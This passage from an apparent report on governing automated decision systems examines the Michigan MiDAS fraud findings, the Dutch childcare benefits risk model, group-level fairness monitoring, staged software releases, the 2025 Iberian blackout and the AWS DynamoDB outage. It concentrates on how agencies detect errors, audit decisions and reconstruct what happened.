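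If a language model made the decisions and its instructions misstated "good cause", the agency would have to reconsider every refusal made under those instructions, whatever the stated reason.

An agency that has not stored which rule version each decision used can try to work it out from the dates. The answer may be wrong if a new version reached one office a week late, or if the system recalculated an old month under a newer rule.

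Correcting a rule may also show that the agency paid some people too much. Whether to reclaim that money is a separate policy choice, and someone with authority has to make it before the system demands repayment.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had to reopen tens of thousands of decisions made by MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in unemployment benefits. The state's unemployment agency had been short of money since the 2008 recession and owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. State auditors also thought the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency hired private companies to build software that would check eligibility and detect fraud.

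MiDAS began to decide fraud cases automatically in October 2013. It also reviewed cases from the previous six years, so some of its accusations concerned benefits paid in 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that it had automatically added large fines, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. The state took money from people's wages and tax refunds, and some people lost their homes or went bankrupt. When people challenged the accusations, their lawyers found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support the charges.

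Many of the errors came from treating a semantic policy as a structural one. A person commits fraud only if she intends to deceive, but a computer that compares two income figures can find only that they differ. In most of the cases the agency later reversed, the person had received money she was not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. In others, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them in the weeks she claimed benefits. This resembles the timing error behind Robodebt.

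After changing the system in 2015, the agency began to check its old findings. Its first review covered 22,427 cases and decided that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 93% figure measures only reversed findings of fraud, although people often quote it as the system's error rate. Some of the people cleared may still have been paid more than they were entitled to.

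State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a fuller review, which covered every case between October 2013 and August 2015 in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed:

| How the agency made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
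| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M* reports that the agency overturned 43,928 findings in total, about 70% of those it reviewed. The investigators' findings were wrong less often than the computer's, but still almost half the time. Some of the difference may be due to which cases MiDAS passed to the investigators.

Appeals had settled only 4,955 fraud cases from the same period. Even if all of those appeals had succeeded, the review would have corrected almost nine times as many findings. The reversal rate on appeal would not have shown the scale of the problem either. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions of all kinds that reached them, while the agency reversed 70% of the fraud findings it reviewed that nobody had appealed. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, the error rate among all denials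 seems to be far lower than the reversal rate on appeal.

Michigan's agency could at least tell which findings the computer had made alone. With such a list, an agency can suspend collection on every doubtful case at once and then examine each one. Deciding the cases takes longer because a database query can't establish whether someone meant to deceive. Michigan finished its review in August 2017, two years after the last decision it covered.

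The agency then owed refunds of more than $20.8 million. Most people whose fraud findings it reversed were not due a refund, often because it had never collected the penalty. In May 2017, with the review still under way, State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 13% of them were owed one.

Compensation for the other harm took much longer. Claimants sued in 2015, and the state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022. People from whom it had wrongly collected money then had to submit a claim form by 14 April 2023, according to the State of Michigan's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023). A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS started accusing people. About 3,000 people shared the settlement, or roughly $6,700 each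 before legal fees. Carr reports that some of the people MiDAS had accused were still failing credit checks.

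## Effects that no single record shows

Case reviews, audits and appeals look for wrong decisions. But an agency can harm people even when each decision follows approved policy, because of how the burden falls across groups or how one decision affects the next.

Suppose the benefits agency's risk model scores a million renewals a year, and the director has approved a policy of checking the 100,000 with the highest scores. When staff check a renewal, the claimant has to send in documents and wait six weeks for her money. One claimant in five moved to the country within the past ten years.

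| | Recent arrivals | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Sent for checking | 40,000 (20%) | 60,000 (7.5%) |
| Checked claims with a real error | 10% | 10% |
| Checked claims that are correct, but whose documents arrive late | 15% | 5% |
| Checked claims that staff record as wrong | 10,000 (25%) | 9,000 (15%) |

Every checked file records that the agency asked for documents because the score was among the highest. An auditor who opened any of these files would find that staff had followed the policy. Only the totals show that recent arrivals are 2.7 times as likely to wait six weeks. The agency can calculate these totals from its log of all one million renewals, so they avoid the uncertainty that small samples create in regional error rates.

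A gap like this does not prove that the policy is unfair. If recent arrivals made more mistakes, checking them more often might save them from debts later. In this example they make no more mistakes than other people, but the agency cannot see that, because its staff record a claim as wrong when the documents are late. The agency sees error rates of 25% and 15%, concludes that the model was right, and trains next year's model on the results. The new model will then give recent arrivals even higher scores. To find the real error rates, the agency would have to check some claims picked at random and telephone anyone who had not replied.

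A fault that several agencies share can also do more harm than their error rates suggest. Suppose a million people apply to three agencies, each of which wrongly refuses 1% of them. If the mistakes are independent, about one person loses all three benefits. If the agencies use the same model and it wrongly refuses the same people at all three, 10,000 people lose all three benefits.

Automated systems can also react to each other. For example, a housing system might suspend payments while a claimant's income support is under review, and an income system might open a review whenever housing payments stop. One late document could then stop both benefits, and neither system would resume payments until the other did. Each system's log would show a correctly applied rule. Trading programs reacted to each other in a similar way, but much faster, in the 2010 flash crash.

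### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch benefits agency, Toeslagen, stopped parents' childcare benefits and demanded large repayments over small mistakes. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Toeslagen had used a risk model to choose some of the people it checked, and later inquiries tried to establish what part the model had played.

Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains how the model worked. Between April 2013 and November 2019, it scored draft decisions on childcare and housing benefit each month before the payments went out. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.05. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for, without knowing the score or why the model had selected the application. The model had learned from past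 applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and Toeslagen kept adding newly checked ones, including some picked at random.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Its influence shrank over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, so in this respect the new cases made the model less biased. Toeslagen removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. Toeslagen also used the age of the applicant's citizen service number to estimate how long she had been in the country. In a later letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the ministry acknowledged that this indicator was also linked to nationality.

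Officials, not the model, decided who was entitled to benefits, and until the end of 2019 they applied the law strictly. They could stop a childcare benefit and reclaim it because some information was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution. Toeslagen could also wrongly cut a parent's benefit if it failed to record her documents properly.

Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports that the model selected nearly 93,000 applications and that officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them. The study also sampled 100 childcare benefits that officials had stopped after the model selected them. Toeslagen had written to 92 of these applicants for information, and 88 had not fully replied. It sent a reminder to only six of the 88, although the law required one before it could stop a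 benefit. Because a missing or incomplete reply does not show that an application was wrong, the 60% to 70% figure may overstate how many of the selected applications contained errors.

The study compared 1,200 files that the model selected with 1,200 from other kinds of checks, and found no sign that officials treated the model's selections more harshly. For housing benefit, the comparison was weak because the other group was unsuitable. The comparison also could not detect harsh treatment that both groups received. Among childcare applicants who had not fully replied, Toeslagen sent reminders to 71 of the 221 selected by the model and 14 of the 197 in the comparison group.

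Officials put a "treat differently" mark on 233 of the 600 childcare files that the model had selected, compared with 186 of 600 in the other group. Every later change or application from a person with this mark went to an official. One selection could therefore lead to many more checks, though officials rarely asked for new evidence during those checks.

One instruction also harmed hundreds of people at once. According to Belastingdienst (2021), for twelve days in February 2016 the tax authority treated every childcare debt above €3,000 a year, and debts above €5,000 for other benefits, as the result of intent or gross negligence. It did this without checking, only to keep the workload manageable. The 990 people affected could not get a repayment plan based on what they could afford and had to repay everything within 24 months.

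### What the Dutch inquiries could reconstruct

According to another letter from Ministerie van Financiën (2021), a person's risk score is a poor guide to their chance of selection, because that also depends on everyone else's scores. The model's effect becomes clear only across a larger group. Toeslagen first examined the results this way in late 2019, more than six years after it started using the model, when an advisory committee asked about the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month. People with low incomes, without partners or without Dutch nationality were over-represented.

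A 2022 analysis compared the people officials had checked with everyone who received the benefit. Its annex, *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, shows that 86% of all childcare applicants had a partner, but only 23% of those selected did. The average amount of social assistance was €123 among all applicants and €1,172 among those selected. The ministry noted that people with low incomes receive the highest benefits, which explains part of the difference, but it could not rule out bias.

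None of the 2,400 files in the 2024 study mentioned nationality, because the model had used it before each case reached an official. A reviewer who read only the files would have concluded that nationality played no part.

The inquiries could not reconstruct why the model had selected a particular person. The 2024 study did not assess whether individual decisions had been right, because the rules and the available information might have changed since. The ministry gave parliament more than 70 documents about the model but could not guarantee that the set was complete, because staff had not filed most of them centrally.

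It also had to correct what it had told parliament about who had used the scores. In December 2021, it said that Toeslagen's fraud investigations had not used them. Four months later, it reported that they had, and that Toeslagen had also used the scores in work on terrorist financing. Staff had not recorded one-off requests for scores, so nobody could later list everyone who had received the scores.

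### Approving limits for systems that act in milliseconds

A benefits agency can delay a payment while an official reviews it, but a device that protects a power station from high voltage has to act in a fraction of a second, so nobody can approve each disconnection. People instead approve an *operating limit*, a range within which the equipment may run without further approval. For example, the upper voltage limit on the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid in 2025 was 435 kV in Spain and 420 kV in Portugal.

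An *automatic cut-off* acts when a measurement crosses a limit. It may disconnect a machine, pause a program or *throttle* requests (accept fewer at a time). If the benefits agency's system usually issues 300 repayment demands a day, a cut-off could hold any beyond 600 until an official finds out why the number rose.

New software needs a different safeguard, because it can be wrong while every measurement stays within its limits. In a *staged release*, a new version handles a small share of the work first. The benefits agency makes about 27,400 decisions a day. If a new version wrongly refused 5% of claimants, it would harm about 9,600 people in a week if used for every case, but about 96 if used for 1% of cases. Staff could compare its refusals with the old version's before extending it to 10% of cases and then to all of them. But a fault that affects one case in 100,000, or that occurs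 only under a full load, would probably not appear among the first week's 1,900 decisions.

If the new version does badly, the agency can *roll back* to the old one. Rolling back stops further harm but does not recall letters or return money, so the agency still has to find and correct the decisions the new version made.

People who oversee such a system review the limits and the evidence for them, the results of each release stage, and how often the cut-offs triggered or nearly triggered. They should also rehearse recovery and test how the cut-offs behave together, because one that protects a single machine can shift the load to others. For AI agents, Bengio and colleagues include interruptibility (the ability to stop an agent) and the stability of groups of agents among their ten principles, but they say practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched.

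Two large failures in 2025 show what can go wrong with this approach, although neither was a failure of AI. One began in an interconnected power grid and the other in conventional automation software.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to Digital Substation, restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, set up an expert panel to investigate, led by experts from two operators that the blackout had not affected. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the results, gives this sequence:

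| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts (MW) disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Generators help control voltage by supplying or absorbing *reactive power*, which flows back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage. Many of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When high voltage made a plant disconnect, the plant protected its equipment but also stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

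The operators could lower the voltage with equipment called shunt reactors, but staff had to connect them by hand. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was already in use at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest. Automatic emergency plans then cut off customers in both countries. Cutting off customers can help when a grid has too little power, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

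Some measurements were still within their limits when the failure began. When the first transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), well below the Spanish limit of 435 kV. But a protection device on the transformer's lower-voltage side had detected too high a voltage there.

Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents did not count the high voltage in Spain either. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), which reproduces part of the panel's report, reports that the voltage was more than 10% above its reference value for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a violation only after 30. Swings in the grid earlier that day met none of the scale's criteria.

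Many generators, though, had protection settings that did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, and some conventional power stations did not provide the voltage control that the rules required. The panel found no single cause. An auditor who checked each plant against its own requirements would have found some of these faults. To explain the blackout, the auditor would also have had to study how the plants affected one another.

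The panel began work on 12 May 2025 and published a factual report on 3 October, more than five months after the blackout. It published its final report on 20 March 2026, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The panel spent much of the first phase obtaining data, which took about 150 formal requests, according to Lusa (2025). ENTSO-E's *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), a letter to the Spanish government, asked for help because companies were reluctant to share data, citing confidentiality. Operators in Portugal and France delivered their data on time, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026).

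WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that it could not determine why some generators had disconnected, because their owners said they had no fault recordings. The panel also struggled to put events in order because not all the clocks agreed closely enough. Although a half-second clock error would hardly matter to a benefits agency, in a failure this fast it can make an effect appear to come before its cause.

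pv magazine reports that local network operators also had no production data for generators below 1 MW, mostly rooftop solar panels, and that two manufacturers of solar equipment volunteered combined figures. In the minute before the first large disconnection, net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW. Enlit reports that rooftop panels may have switched off, people may have used more electricity, or both. The surviving records are not enough to determine which happened. The panel's 22 recommendations include a standard way of collecting data, so that future investigators do not have to ask each company for whatever data it kept.

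### The Amazon Web Services outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations. On the night of 19 October 2025, one of its databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) traces the failure to the software that maintained the database's entries in DNS, the system that translates domain names into IP addresses.

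One program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans that listed which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to put these plans into effect, so that the others could continue if one failed. The failure happened in these steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
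3. The first Enactor finally applied its old plan over the newer one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor deleted old plans as part of its normal clean-up, including the one that was now in use.

This left the database's main address pointing to no machines, and the faulty state kept every Enactor from applying a new plan. Checking a plan's age, keeping several Enactors and deleting old plans were each sensible precautions, but together they produced a fault the software could not repair. Engineers identified the source within 50 minutes and had manually restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

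The outage continued for almost another 12 hours because other automated systems depended on the database. One of them managed the physical servers that run customers' programs. It had lost contact with many of these servers and tried to reconnect to them all at once, which took so long that the attempts expired and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this situation. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines.

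Another safeguard then made things worse. AWS removes equipment from service when it fails an automatic health check. Some new servers failed this check because their network settings had not yet arrived, so the system kept removing working equipment and putting it back. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off part of this automation, which brought the working equipment back. They switched the automation on again that afternoon.

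AWS had published its explanation by 23 October, three days after the outage ended. It worked much faster than the Iberian panel, partly because it ran the failed systems itself and did not have to request data from dozens of other companies. But AWS did not explain in the summary why the first Enactor was so slow, and it included no logs that outsiders could use to check its account. AWS commits to publishing such summaries after major failures and keeping them available for at least five years.

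The company switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also planned to test the recovery procedure that had broken down and to limit how much equipment a failed health check could remove. The Iberian grid had no such limit on cut-offs either, so nothing stopped one generator after another from disconnecting.

### Monitoring groups and whole systems

To find harm that individual records do not show, the benefits agency has to compare totals. Each month, it could count refusals, checks and repayment demands for each group of claimants, measure their waiting times, and compare the people it checked with everyone who received the benefit. It could also watch for sudden changes across the whole system. A daily count would have shown a jump in the Dutch tax authority's labels for gross negligence in February 2016, although managers had ordered that change.

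Monitoring of this kind produces false alarms. If the agency compares 20 groups under each of its 500 rules every month, it makes 10,000 comparisons a month. With the usual 95% test, about 500 of them would raise an alarm even if no group fared differently from the rest. The agency can use a stricter test, but then it will miss smaller differences. Someone also has to decide how large a gap requires action, and investigate its causes before changing the policy.

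To find out whether the risk model burdens people of one nationality, religion or state of health more than others, the agency needs sensitive data about who belongs to which group. Deleting this data makes unfairness harder to measure but does not make the model fair, because other facts can stand in for the deleted data, as the age of a citizen service number did in the Netherlands.

Keeping such data is risky, however. The agency could start using a list of claimants' nationalities to select people for checks, or somebody could steal the list. Toeslagen's risk scores spread from benefit checks to fraud investigations without parliament knowing, and the same could happen to a database kept for testing fairness.

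One compromise is to keep the sensitive data outside the agency. The agency could send case numbers and outcomes to the national statistics office, which would match them with nationality and return only totals. The officials who decide claims would never see anyone's nationality. Toeslagen did something similar when it removed applicants' second nationalities from its working systems and kept one copy, which only a few staff could open, for investigations already under way.

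Totals can still identify people when a group is small. If a table shows that the agency refused all three claimants of one nationality in a village, their neighbours will know who was refused. Statistics offices often hide such small numbers, but this can hide a rule that treats a small minority badly. An independent auditor with access to the full figures would have to check the groups that the published tables leave out.
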